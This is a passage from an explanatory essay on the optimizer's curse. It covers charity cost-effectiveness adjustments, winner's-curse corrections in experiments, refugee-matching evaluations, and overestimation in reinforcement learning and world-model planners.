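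### What GiveWell does

According to Salisbury, GiveWell's staff try to deal with the problem by adjusting individual inputs to a calculation, such as the effect of a treatment, until each one reflects what they believe.

The largest adjustment he describes is for deworming, which treats children for parasitic worms. A long-term study found that it raised their adult income by 10%. Nobody has replicated this, and the gain seems too large given deworming's small effects on things like years of schooling. GiveWell therefore multiplies the gain by 0.13, which leaves 1.3%. With a prior mean of zero, that is the right shrinkage weight if the error size is about 2.6 times the standard deviation of the prior. GiveWell keeps 74% of the measured effect of vitamin A supplements, and nearly all of the effect of seasonal malaria medicine, for which the evidence is much better.

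Noah Haber, who won a prize in GiveWell's contest for criticism of its work, proposed a different method. He would describe the uncertainty in every input, simulate the result many times, and rank programs by a low figure such as the 20th percentile, which 80% of the simulated results exceed.

GiveWell rejected Haber's rule because it would penalize uncertain programs twice. Suppose that after shrinkage one program has a posterior mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and another has a posterior mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 10. If both distributions are normal, their 20th percentiles are 8.3 and 6.6. Haber's rule would choose the first program, although the second does more good on average. GiveWell's objection is sound if the shrinkage was right. If the staff have underestimated the errors, a second penalty may make the ranking more accurate.

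Salisbury found cases where GiveWell hadn't been skeptical enough. Mosquitoes in some countries have become resistant to the insecticide on bed nets. GiveWell had estimated resistance by averaging each country's test results, which ranged from 0% to 100% in many countries. GiveWell reduced the estimated benefit of nets by 59% in Chad but by 14% in Nigeria, although the two are neighbors. Salisbury thinks the difference is mostly noise and may have directed money away from Chad.

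Another calculation attributed 36% of young children's deaths from diarrhea in one Nigerian state to rotavirus, but only 2% in the Indian state of Bihar. The Bihar figure implied that a rotavirus vaccine would prevent almost none of these deaths there, yet a trial in India had found that the vaccine reduced severe stomach infections by 54%. Salisbury warns that dividing data by age, region and disease makes it especially easy to select noise.

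People apply skepticism unevenly when they do it one input at a time, as these mistakes show. A program can rank first because its evidence was favorable by chance or because the staff discounted that evidence too little. GiveWell can't easily check its discounts, because nobody knows the true effect of deworming on income. Salisbury acknowledges that the 87% cut could be too large or too small.

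He still prefers adjusting the inputs to correcting only the final result, because people have a better sense of how much deworming might raise incomes than of how cost-effective a whole program should be. But adjusting the inputs can't fix a calculation that leaves out an important benefit or harm. Neither can a simulation, which covers only the uncertainties someone has put into it.

### Several independent lines of argument

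Chris Smith recommends looking for options that seem good from several points of view. His example is insecticide-treated bed nets. One faulty study wouldn't overturn the case for them, because several kinds of evidence support it. Randomized trials have found that nets reduce deaths, and malaria tends to decline where people receive them. Separate evidence also supports each step of the explanation: the insecticide kills mosquitoes and still works on a net, people who sleep under nets get fewer bites, and fewer bites lead to fewer cases of malaria.

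GiveWell also considers evidence from outside its calculations, such as expert opinion and a charity's track record. Salisbury spoke to decision makers in finance and philanthropy, and none of them said they would rely entirely on a quantitative model. One reason they gave was that a single bad assumption could mislead them.

In Bayesian terms, independent arguments reduce the error size. If the executive has four independent estimates of the untried technology, each with an error size of 100 million, their average has an error size of 50 million, and the shrinkage weight rises from 0.04 to 0.14. But if all the analysts rely on the same industry report and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the error size of the average falls only to about 92 million.

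The optimizer's curse can also inflate the number of arguments in an option's favor. Suppose a hundred worthless projects each face ten independent tests, and each project has a 50% chance of passing any given test by luck. About two times in three, at least one project will pass nine or more. Someone who looked only at that project would think it had broad support.

How people combine the arguments also matters. Suppose three models value a project at 5 and a fourth values it at 10,000. The average is about 2,500, almost all of it due to the fourth model. The median is 5, so using it protects against one absurd model. But if there is a one-in-four chance that the fourth model is right, the project is worth about 2,500 on average, and the median ignores nearly all of that value. Choosing between the average and the median requires judging how far to trust the fourth model, and Chris Smith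 doubts that people can express that kind of judgment as a number.

He also suggests funding some programs whose effects people can measure quickly. Funders would then learn how far off their estimates were and, over the years, build up the records that a well-grounded prior requires.

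## Checking the winner on new data

An executive who doesn't trust her prior or her analysts' error sizes can instead estimate the winner's value again from data she didn't use to choose it. The new estimate will also have an error, but that error didn't affect which project she chose.

### Splitting the data

*Sample splitting* applies this idea to data she already has. Suppose a company shows several versions of a web page to randomly assigned customers. It uses half of the customers to choose a version and the other half to estimate how well that version does. Write V¹ and V² for the estimates from the two halves, and i* for the option with the highest V¹. Then

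E[V²(i*) | V¹] = μ(i*).

Once the company knows V¹, i* is fixed. The errors in V² are independent of V¹, so V² is unbiased for i*, as it is for any other option. Expected disappointment is therefore zero whatever the distribution of the errors, and the company doesn't need a prior.

However, the estimate of the winner's value comes from half the data, so its typical error is about 1.4 times as large. The choice also gets worse. Berman and colleagues give a formula for two options, one of which is better by Δ. If the estimated difference between them has an error with standard deviation s, the average regret is Δ·Φ(−Δ/s), where Φ(−z) is the probability that a normal draw falls more than z standard deviations below its mean. If Δ and s are both $1 million, the regret is about $159,000. Choosing with half the data multiplies s by √2 and raises the regret to about $240,000.

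In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023) ran simulations based on JOBSTART, a trial of job training for high-school dropouts at 13 US sites in the 1980s. When they chose the best site using half the data instead of all of it, the average effect of the chosen site was more than 25% lower.

*Cross-fitting* wastes less data. The company chooses a version on the first half of the data and evaluates it on the second, then does the reverse, and averages the two results. But the company may choose a different version on each half, and the average then describes a mixture of the two. If the company then adopts the version that does best on all the data, the cross-fitted figure tends to be slightly too low, because choices based on half the data are worse.

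### Correcting the estimate without splitting

Andrews and colleagues correct the winner's estimate while using all the data for both purposes. Their *conditional* method uses the fact that the winning estimate must have been higher than the runner-up's. Suppose the winner's estimate is 12 million, with a normal error of size 4 million, and the runner-up's independent estimate is 8 million. The correction, which Andrews and colleagues derive for any number of options, then works as follows:

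1. Pick a possible true value for the winner, and work out how its estimates would be distributed.
2. Discard all estimates below 8 million, because the project would have lost with any of those.
3. Find the true value for which half of the remaining estimates are above 12 million and half are below. Here it is 10.7 million.

This corrected figure is equally likely to be too high or too low. It depends heavily on how close the runner-up came.

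| Runner-up's estimate | Winner's estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12.0 |
| 4 | 12 | 11.9 |
| 8 | 12 | 10.7 |
| 11 | 12 | 1.7 |

The correction is close to zero for a clear winner but very large and uncertain in a near tie. In the last row, the method's 95% confidence interval, a range calculated to contain the true value 95% of the time, runs from about −47 million to 18 million.

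A *projection* interval is simpler. It is wide enough that, if every option had an interval calculated this way, all of them would contain their true values 95% of the time, so the winner's interval is valid whichever option wins. With 100 options, it extends about 3.5 standard errors on either side of the estimate, instead of the usual 1.96. It stays that wide even when there is a clear winner.

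For most purposes, Andrews and colleagues recommend a *hybrid* of the projection and conditional methods. They calculate a very cautious projection interval, such as one with 99.5% coverage, then apply the conditional method only to true values inside it. In the near tie, the hybrid interval can't extend below about −0.1 million. It contains the true value 95% of the time on average across all the options that might win, whereas the conditional interval does so for each possible winner separately.

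In one application to real data, Andrews and colleagues selected the neighborhoods in 50 US urban areas where children from poorer families seemed most likely to earn more as adults. According to the raw estimates, growing up there would place these children 12.25 percentile points higher in the income distribution than growing up in the average neighborhood where families with housing vouchers lived. The average hybrid estimate was 10.27 points and the average conditional estimate was 8.19. The raw intervals were 1.13 points wide on average, the hybrid ones 3.58 and the conditional ones 21.46. Most of the estimated gain therefore remained after correction, but the raw intervals had greatly understated the uncertainty.

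In JOBSTART, a center in San Jose raised participants' earnings by more than $6,500 over two years, while the other 12 sites had small effects. The government then tried to copy the San Jose program at 12 new sites, where earnings fell by $1,135. Andrews and colleagues concluded that the curse alone couldn't explain this failure. In simulations based on the original results, the raw estimate for the best site was too high about 85% of the time, but applying the conditional and hybrid corrections to the actual data hardly changed the San Jose estimate. The center had also done well in a separate trial, and it may have had connections with local employers that the new sites lacked. The original data are no longer accessible, so the researchers had to reconstruct the error sizes from published results.

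### When a correction is worthwhile

Berman and colleagues argue that the right correction depends on what a company wants to know. They distinguish three quantities:

- The *selective winner's curse* is their name for the disappointment in a single decision. It matters to a company that wants to forecast how the version it adopts will perform.
- The *global winner's curse* is the winning estimate minus the best option's true value. They connect it with tests of new versions against an established default.
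- *Regret* depends only on which option the company picks, not on its estimate.

They simulated experiments with two versions and 20 to 100 customers. The table shows which method they recommend for reducing the average error, depending on the true difference between the versions, measured in standard deviations of individual customers' results.

| Difference | Value of the chosen version | Value of the best version | Choosing a version |
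|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | Makes no difference |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | Highest raw estimate |
| 0.8 | Raw estimate | Raw estimate | Highest raw estimate |

So a company with no useful prior should use all its data to choose, then correct the winner's estimate if it needs a forecast. Corrections make estimates more variable, so after correcting a new version's result, the company may no longer be able to show that the version beats the default.

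Past experiments give some idea of the true difference, which nobody knows in advance. Berman and colleagues also ran simulations based on experiments on Optimizely, a platform for testing web pages, where they estimate that 82% of new versions have no effect. The best two versions typically differed by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, so corrections were usually worthwhile. Cross-fitting had the smallest average error when there were few versions, and Bayesian shrinkage had the smallest average squared error.

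### Choosing a quantity

Some decisions involve choosing a quantity instead of an option from a list. Suppose a shop is deciding how much bread to stock, and its daily loss is the square of the gap between stock and demand. Demand has a variance of 100, and the shop has records for 20 days. The stock level that would have cost least over those days is their average demand. On average, that level would have cost 95 a day over the recorded days, but it will cost 105 a day in the future. The past figure is too low because each recorded day pulled the average toward its own demand, which future days could not do.

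Iyengar, Lam and Wang estimate this gap directly in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*. Their method calculates how far each observation moves the decision and how much that move lowers the cost for the same observation. It then adds the total to the apparent cost. In the bread example, the correction is twice the variance divided by the number of days, or 10. The method generalizes the Akaike information criterion of 1974, which penalizes a statistical model for each parameter fitted to the data.

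The usual alternative is *cross-validation*. In the five-fold version, the shop chooses its stock using four fifths of the days, evaluates it on the remaining fifth, and repeats this for each fifth. The estimated cost would be about 106.3, which is slightly too high because each decision uses only 16 days of data. Leaving out one day at a time gives about 105.3, but the shop has to solve the problem 20 times. The information criterion requires solving it only once, which matters when each solution takes hours.

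Iyengar and colleagues tested the criterion on an investor's choice of how cautious to be with a portfolio of 40 assets, given 100 observations. The raw figures understated the true cost, and five-fold cross-validation overstated it. The criterion's estimate was close enough to the true cost to identify the best level of caution. However, the criterion is less general than cross-validation because it requires a formula for the cost and for how the data determine the decision.

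The shop can also use its demand records to work out what any amount of bread would have cost on a given day. Many decision makers can't do this for the options they didn't choose. For example, a refugee's employment record shows only whether she found work in the city where she went, not whether she would have found work elsewhere.

### Filling in the missing outcomes with a model

Researchers often deal with this gap by fitting a model that predicts the missing outcomes. They use the model to find a good *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to each person, and then use predictions again to estimate how much the policy would improve results. This is called *model-based* evaluation.

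*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, by Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and Bryce McLaughlin, reviews 55 papers from a decade of *Management Science* that used a fitted model to optimize a decision and reported an improvement. All but two relied on model-based evaluation, and 35 of those 53 used the same fitted model to choose the policy and to evaluate it. Many defended the practice by showing that the model was accurate (25 papers) or that its results were stable when the data changed (19). Nine gave confidence intervals, but none of the intervals allowed for the optimization.

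Splitting the data and fitting a separate model to each half seems like an obvious remedy, and four of the papers did something similar. But it works only if the predictions are unbiased. If the estimate of option i also has a systematic error B(i), the equation for sample splitting becomes

E[V²(i*) | V¹] = μ(i*) + B(i*).

The model fitted to the first half has much the same systematic error. The search therefore tends to pick options with a large, positive B, and the second model overestimates them too.

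Bastani and colleagues show this with a one-variable example. Suppose a drug's benefit rises in a straight line from 0 at a dose of 0 to 100 at a dose of 0.99, then falls steeply to 0 at a dose of 1. Researchers have unlimited records of patients who received random doses between 0 and 1, and they fit a straight line through the origin.

1. The best-fitting line has a slope of 99.5.
2. It is very accurate for 99% of the patients and accounts for 96% of the variance in their outcomes.
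3. The line is highest at a dose of 1, so the researchers choose that dose and expect a benefit of 99.5.
4. The true benefit at that dose is zero.

None of the expected benefit is real, although a dose of 0.99 would have given a benefit of 100. Few patients received doses in the range where the line is badly wrong, so the error hardly affects its average accuracy. Splitting the records doesn't help, because both halves produce the same line. Moving the peak even closer to 1 can make the line as accurate as we like without improving the chosen dose.

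This model is misspecified because a straight line can't represent the true curve. The three researchers acknowledge that a benefit is unlikely to collapse so suddenly in practice. But a model with many variables has many rare combinations of personal characteristics and actions, and it can be wrong about any of them.

### How regularization causes the same failure

A more flexible model could represent the true curve, but it would also fit noise. Researchers prevent this with *regularization*, usually by penalizing large coefficients or otherwise keeping the model simple. Bastani and colleagues show that regularization can cause the curse even when the model can represent the true curve exactly.

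Their example has two cities, A and B, and one characteristic, x, which averages zero across refugees. A refugee's true outcome is bx in either city, with b positive, so it makes no difference who goes where. But nearly all past refugees went to B. The data can't show whether x matters in both cities or only in B, because the predictions for people in B are almost identical either way.

One common penalty, used in *ridge regression*, is proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients. A single coefficient of b adds b² to this sum, while two coefficients of b/2 add only b²/2. The fitted model therefore splits the effect equally between x in general and x in city B. It correctly predicts bx in B but wrongly predicts bx/2 in A.

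If b is 10, a refugee with x = −2 has a true outcome of −20 in both cities, but the model predicts −10 in A. The optimized policy sends everyone with a negative x to A. If x follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the policy's estimated value is too high by about 0.2b on average, although its true gain is zero. Fitting the model to a second sample would split the coefficients the same way, so the false gain would look stable. It would disappear if the data included enough refugees in A to estimate outcomes there.

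### A simulation in which no match could help

In 2018 Kirk Bansak and colleagues proposed assigning refugees to US cities using a model of who would find work where. Agencies in several countries have used such methods to place thousands of people. Using model-based evaluation, the 2018 study and a later one by Narges Ahani and colleagues estimated that better matching would raise employment by 22% to 75%.

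Bastani and colleagues built a simulation that resembled the US data, with 43 locations, 33,000 past refugees and 1,000 new ones to place. Each refugee's chance of finding work was the average of a number for the refugee and a number for the location. Once every place was full, moving refugees around could change who found work but not the expected total, so no policy could beat random assignment.

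Model-based evaluation still showed gains of around 60% with the 2018 study's approach, which fits a large set of decision trees for each location. Two other kinds of model produced smaller false gains. Ahani's check evaluates the policy with models fitted to resampled versions of the data. It didn't reduce the false gain for one kind of model, reduced it for the decision trees, and removed most of it for the third kind, which also gave large errors in other versions of the simulation.

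The simulation shows that the published method could have produced apparent gains of that size even if there were no real gains, but it doesn't show that the published gains are false.

### Inverse probability weighting

Bastani and colleagues favor an evaluation that uses only real outcomes. By chance, some past refugees went to the same city that the new policy would have chosen for them. *Inverse probability weighting* divides each of these refugees' outcomes by p, the probability that the refugee would go to that city, and counts everyone else as zero. If Y is a refugee's outcome in the city that the policy chooses, the average contribution is

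p × (Y/p) + (1 − p) × 0 = Y.

The estimate is therefore unbiased, as long as the outcomes used to evaluate the policy weren't also used to choose it. It doesn't require a model of employment, but the assignment probabilities must be known or well estimated, and each refugee must have had some chance of being assigned to the city where the policy would send them.

The main drawback is that very few refugees went to the city that the policy chose for them. If the 43 locations were equally large, only about 23 of 1,000 would have. With an employment rate of 34%, an estimate based on 23 people has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, which is as large as the gain that researchers hope to detect. Locations that received few refugees increase the error further, because a refugee who had a 1% chance of being sent to one counts as 100 people in the estimate.

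Bastani and colleagues call this the problem of "medium data". About 30,000 records are enough to fit a model that looks accurate, but too few for an unbiased check to show if it is inaccurate.

An *augmented* version reduces the scatter by combining the two approaches. It starts with the model's prediction for every refugee, then corrects the prediction errors using the refugees who match. If the assignment probabilities are right and the model was fitted on separate data, the estimate is unbiased even if the model is poor, though a poor model makes it less precise.

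Another approach is to choose a policy that the available data can test. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, calculate the best trade-off between a policy's expected gain and its chance of passing a statistical test. The policies most likely to pass stay close to past practice and change only the probabilities of each assignment. These policies have a smaller expected gain but provide better evidence that the gain is real.

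### The reply from the refugee-matching researchers

Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism to both groups before publishing it. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) responded in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* by evaluating their policies with inverse probability weighting. They used the original data, models and assignments from 2018, and a newer set of models with assignments for all of 2016. About 34% of the refugees had found work under the actual assignments. The table shows the estimated gains in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses. In the "pooled" rows, the researchers treated all the small locations as one.

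| Data | Model-based | Inverse probability weighting | Augmented version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.2 | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) |
| Original, pooled | 12.5 | 17.7 (4.2 to 31.1) | 14.6 (1.4 to 27.7) |
| Newer | 8.4 | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |
| Newer, pooled | 7.8 | 1.6 (−7.7 to 10.9) | 7.1 (0.2 to 13.9) |

Bansak and colleagues conclude that the curse did not produce their original results. Every estimated gain in their variations was positive, and roughly four fifths of the intervals excluded zero. This is good evidence that matching helps. The model-based figures also aren't consistently higher than the others. But the variations reuse the same refugees, so they aren't independent confirmations. The intervals are also too wide to settle the size of the gain. For the original assignments, they include both the full 13 points and half of that.

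The two groups also disagree about what regularization does. Bansak and colleagues suggest that it made their models understate how much the right city matters, so the true gain could be larger than predicted. In the example with two cities, it had the opposite effect. Both can be right, because when the best city differs from person to person, regularization can shrink those differences and make the predicted gain too small. It can also create false differences when the best city is the same for everyone and one city has few records.

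## AI planners that search a learned model

The refugee-matching researchers optimized a fitted model and then checked the result against real outcomes, but some AI systems optimize one many times a second and act on the result immediately. These systems use a *world model*, a learned model that predicts the results of their actions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, notes that researchers disagree about what the term should cover. For planning, the model must be able to predict the outcome of an action the system hasn't taken.

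A planner for a robot or a car typically works like this:

1. It generates a set of candidate plans, each a short sequence of actions.
2. The world model predicts the outcome of each plan.
3. The planner scores each predicted outcome, usually by adding up the rewards along the way and an estimate of how good the final situation is.
4. It generates new plans that resemble the highest-scoring ones, scores those too, and may repeat this many times.
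5. It carries out the first action of the resulting plan, observes what happens and starts again.

*SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner of this kind that drives simulated cars. Ten times a second, it scores two rounds of 135 plans. Each plan uses 32 numbers to set the steering and acceleration for the next 1.6 seconds, so there would be 10³² possible plans even if each number could take only ten values.

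Each plan is an option, and its predicted score is the estimate. The errors vary widely in size because a world model predicts well in situations like those in its training data and often badly elsewhere. Recordings of competent drivers contain few near misses, so a model trained on them has little basis for predicting what happens if a car pulls out a second too late. Errors also tend to grow with the length of a plan because the model bases each prediction on its previous one. Like the unfamiliar projects in the earlier ranking, unfamiliar plans are therefore likely to come first, especially since unfamiliar plans far outnumber familiar ones.

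*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) says that the search concentrates on action sequences "for which learned error is favorable", but that this doesn't mean every optimized plan lies outside the training data.

Some of a learned model's errors are systematic. Drivers usually brake hard in dangerous situations, so a model trained on driving data can learn to predict more collisions when the car brakes. A planner that used those predictions would avoid braking when braking was most needed. Qu and colleagues therefore penalized their model during training whenever harder braking raised its predicted risk.

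### Overestimates that build up over time

The estimate in step 3 of how good the final situation is can suffer from the curse before any planning starts. Systems often learn such estimates by *Q-learning* or a related method. In Q-learning, a program keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each action, it moves that estimate toward

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

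where r is the reward it received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over all the actions a′ available there. The *discount factor* γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The optimizer's curse tends to make the maximum too high, so the updated estimate is too high as well. The program then uses that estimate to update the preceding situation, where it takes a maximum again. Suppose every situation offers ten equally good actions, and each estimate has a fresh, independent normal error with standard deviation 1. Taking the maximum then adds 1.54 on average. If estimates are already too high by b, the next ones will be too high by γ(b + 1.54), where γ is the discount factor, and b grows until it equals that amount.

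| Steps | Overestimate with γ = 0.9 | Overestimate with γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 14.6 |
| 100 | 13.8 | 97 |
| No limit | 13.8 | 152 |

An error of size 1 can therefore inflate values by about 150. This is close to a worst case, because it requires equally good actions and new errors at every step. Errors shrink when a program stores each value separately and averages over many repeated experiences, but some error may remain however long the program trains if a neural network approximates the values.

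Overestimation can change a program's choices only if it inflates some actions' values more than others. Inflation is greater where there are more actions to choose from or the estimates are noisier. Suppose a program can stop and collect 5, or continue into a game where all ten actions at every step are worthless. Continuing is worth 0, but inflation raises the program's estimate to about 150, so it never stops.

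Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to investigate this overestimation in Q-learning. They assumed that errors are spread evenly between −ε and ε. On average, n such errors divide that range into n + 1 equal gaps, and the highest is one gap below the top. Its average is therefore

ε − 2ε/(n + 1) = ε(n − 1)/(n + 1).

Even a small overestimate can be harmful if the reward is far away. If reaching a goal is worth 1 and each step of delay multiplies the value by γ, two neighboring positions far from the goal have almost the same value, so a slight overestimate can make the worse one look better. Thrun and Schwartz calculated that for a path of 60 steps with five actions at each, Q-learning should fail unless ε is below 0.0094, less than 1% of the final reward.

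They also trained a simulated robot to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. It had five possible moves, and earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for a collision. Their best method failed completely when the discount factor was 0.98 or higher. This failure alone doesn't prove that overestimation was the cause, since distant rewards are hard to learn about for other reasons. But with one kind of neural network, the learned values were often too high by 10 or more, although no true value could exceed 1.

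### Using two sets of estimates

*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) showed how badly Q-learning can overestimate the value of bets in roulette. The program could make any of 170 $1 bets or leave the table with no further gain or loss. Almost every bet lost 5.3 cents on average. After 100,000 rounds of updates to every action, with a discount factor of 0.95, one version of Q-learning valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. Another version, which gave more weight to recent results, valued them at about $9.60. The values were nearly identical because every bet led back to the same table, so each value included the same estimated profit from later bets.

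Van Hasselt's remedy resembles sample splitting. The program keeps two sets of estimates, A and B, and updates only one of them, chosen at random, after each experience. To update A, it uses A to find the best-looking next action, a*, but takes that action's value from B:

move Q_A(s, a) toward r + γ · Q_B(s′, a*).

An action overestimated by chance in A is no more likely than any other to be overestimated in B. In the roulette game, this method approached the correct values much faster.

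The method can underestimate the best action's value, though, because A may not select the best action. Q_B is an unbiased estimate of the selected action's value, so on average it falls short of the best action's value by the regret. If all the actions are equally good, there is no regret and no bias.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) adapted the idea to neural networks in a method called Double DQN. It takes the second set of values from an older copy of the network, which many programs already kept to stabilize training. But the older copy shares some of the current network's errors, so Double DQN removes only part of the bias. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) instead trains two sets of values, each of which helps update the other. This method overestimated less than Double DQN and did better overall on 57 Atari games.

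*Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) keeps several estimates of each action's value and uses the lowest. For ten equally good actions with independent errors of size 1, using the lower of two estimates reduces the overestimate from 1.54 to about 0.67. Using the lowest of four brings it close to zero, and using more than four produces underestimates. The right number of estimates depends on how many actions are about equally good, which isn't known in advance.

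### Why imperfect models can mislead a planner

Qu and colleagues derive the optimizer's curse for their planner. Their first result is the earlier theorem, including the regret bound, with plans as the options. The theorem assumes that each plan's predicted score would be right on average across all the models that different training data might have produced. This assumption is doubtful for models trained on competent driving, because they may be too optimistic about dangerous plans in general.

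Their second result doesn't need this assumption. The chosen plan has a predicted score at least as high as the best plan's. If each score is the true value plus an error, rearranging gives

regret ≤ error of the chosen plan − error of the best plan.

In the executive's table of three projects, the innovative investment had an error of +3 and the warehouse an error of −2, so her regret could be at most 5, and it was actually 1. A planner therefore needs accurate predictions for only two plans, the one it chooses and the one that is really best, but nobody knows in advance which plans those are. A model's average accuracy over its training data is a poor guide to its accuracy on either one.

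*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) compares *policies*, rules that specify how likely the system is to take each action in each situation, and assigns no probabilities to the model's errors. A world model is *exploitable* if it predicts that some policy is better than another when that policy is actually worse.

The paper proves that when the set of policies is large enough, for example when it contains every small variation of some policy, a model that ranks policies incorrectly must put at least one pair in the wrong order. The only exception is a model that predicts the same value for every policy. Any other model that treats some unequal policies as equal also reverses a pair.

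Unless a model's predicted effects are exactly proportional to the true effects, some combination of adjustments to a policy will raise either its true value or its predicted value while lowering the other. Suppose one adjustment raises the true value by 3 per unit and another raises it by 1, while the model predicts increases of 3 and 2. Increasing the first by one unit and decreasing the second by two changes the true value by 3 − 2 = +1, but the predicted value by 3 − 4 = −1.

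Restricting the system to a short list of policies doesn't guarantee safety either, although the paper gives a limit on how far ahead a system can plan while avoiding a weaker form of exploitation. The theorem doesn't establish how large a reversal is or whether a planner will find it. A model that ranks two terrible policies in the wrong order does no harm if it ranks good ones correctly.

### What happens when planners search more

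*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, late 2026) measures how much harm these errors do when a model generates a video of each action's predicted outcome. In one task, a simulated robot has to push a block to a target, and the planner chooses the push whose video shows the best result. The paper measures regret on a scale where the best available action scores 0 and a random one averages 1.

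In the training videos, the robot usually took a standard action, and the researchers varied how often it did something else. When it did so in 5% of the videos, scoring 128 candidates instead of 16 reduced regret from 0.45 to 0.30. When it did so in only 0.5%, regret went from 0.75 to 0.77. The paper warns that scoring more candidates makes over-optimism more likely, especially for actions that are rare in the data. In this experiment, the extra search didn't help when nonstandard actions were rarest, but the increase in regret is too small to show that it was harmful.

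The planner made worse decisions when the videos were most realistic. Average regret was 0.49 on the 22% of decisions with the best image quality and 0.26 on the rest.

In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked why planners fail. A planner may never try a good plan, or it may try one but choose a worse one. To distinguish between these failures, the researchers had the planner's own model score a plan they knew would work.

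- In PushT, a task of pushing a T-shaped block into position, the known solution scored better than everything the planner had tried in 29 of 34 failures. The planner would have chosen it if the search had found it.
- In Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, the planner had always tried something that scored at least as well as the known solution. The model's predictions were at fault in all 67 failures.

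When the researchers calculated the Metaworld scores from real outcomes, a randomly chosen success scored better than a randomly chosen failure 94% of the time. This fell to 54%, hardly better than chance, when they used the model's predictions instead.

On Metaworld, a search four times larger found plans with better predicted scores in 108 of 112 tasks, but the real scores didn't improve with them. With one world model, the number of tasks solved fell from 45 to 43. With another, it rose from 27 to 34, which could easily be chance.

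In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, Younger (2026) gave two sampling planners 128 times as many candidates. The planners had to steer a simulated robot to a series of goals without entering a hazard, using a model trained on a fixed set of recordings.

| Task | Increase in search | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block pushing from video, 5% unusual actions | 8 times | Regret | 0.45 | 0.30 |
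| Block pushing from video, 0.5% unusual actions | 8 times | Regret | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| PushT, first world model | 4 times | Tasks solved, of 96 | 62 | 70 |
| Metaworld, first world model | 4 times | Tasks solved, of 112 | 45 | 43 |
| Robot steering, first planner | 128 times | Average reward | 0.87 | 1.15 |
| Robot steering, second planner | 128 times | Average reward | 0.98 | 0.94 |

Widening the search helped when the model was accurate about the added plans, and otherwise mostly made no difference. None of these experiments showed a clear collapse in performance as the search grew. But the tasks were simulated and the search increased by at most a factor of 128, so the results don't show what would happen with a much larger search.

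### Evidence that the model isn't always to blame

In *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026) kept three world models and their scoring formulas unchanged and replaced only the search. The original planner chose every small movement separately, although two of the models had learned from actions in blocks of five. The new planner chose one movement for each block and held it, using no more computation. Failures fell from 135 to 61 in 1,188 trials, so at least 55% of the original failures were avoidable without improving the model. Allowing for chance, the researchers put the share at 38% or more.

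Yin and colleagues count a failure as the search's fault if a different search would have avoided it. That includes cases where the original search found an unfamiliar plan that the model overrated, so the optimizer's curse could still have caused half or more of the failures. The result does show that a developer who blames every failure on the model and spends money on a better one may be fixing the wrong part.

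Younger measured over-optimism directly by comparing the reward each planner predicted with the reward it then received. Every planner overestimated its reward, by 2.05 to 2.19 when planning 10 steps ahead and by 2.41 to 2.56 when planning 30 steps ahead. These errors are large, since the average reward for a whole episode was below 3. A gradient-based search that started from a sampled plan was about as over-optimistic as the planners that sampled plans at random, even though it climbs the predicted score directly and so might be expected to exploit errors more.

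Part of this overestimation came from training rather than the optimizer's curse. Younger deliberately biased the value estimate upward, penalizing underestimates more than overestimates, so that it would reflect the better actions in the recordings. The estimate would therefore have been too high even for a plan chosen at random. The comparison shows that gradient search added little or no overestimation beyond that of the sampling planners, but it doesn't show how much came from searching itself. Younger also tested only two tasks, each with two controls, where sampling already covers the possibilities fairly well.

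### Pessimism about unfamiliar plans

The most common remedy is *pessimism*, which ranks plans by their predicted score minus a penalty for uncertainty:

adjusted score = estimate − k × error size.

Shrinkage raises an estimate that is below the prior mean, but pessimism lowers every estimate. In the example with 90 familiar projects and 10 unfamiliar ones, all equally good, an unfamiliar project ranks first 89% of the time when k is 0. This falls to about half when k is 1 and to about 15% when k is 2, close to the fair rate of 10%.

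A planner can estimate the size of the error by training several world models and measuring how much their predictions differ. But models trained on the same data can all be wrong in the same way, and a penalty based on misjudged uncertainty gives little protection. Kim and colleagues tested four pessimistic rules with videos in which 5% of actions were unusual. Averaged over four sets of tasks, regret was about 0.28 to 0.30 for the three rules that used a single world model and 0.24 for the rule that used ten. It was 0.26 for their standard planner, which had no uncertainty penalty but favored actions that were common in the data.

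A pessimistic planner also rejects some unfamiliar plans that are better. That may be acceptable for a car in traffic, but a planner that always penalizes unfamiliar plans will never learn which ones it was wrong to reject.

### Staying close to known data

The standard planner in that comparison represents a second remedy. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to

(how often the action occurs in the data) × e^(predicted value / β).

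When β is very small, the planner takes the action with the highest predicted value, and when β is very large, it chooses actions about as often as they appear in the data. In between, a rare action needs a higher predicted value than a common one to be chosen as often. For example, if one action makes up 50% of the data and another 0.5%, the two are equally likely to be chosen only if the second's predicted value is higher by β × ln 100, or about 4.6β. The planner can apply this rule without an estimate of where the model is wrong.

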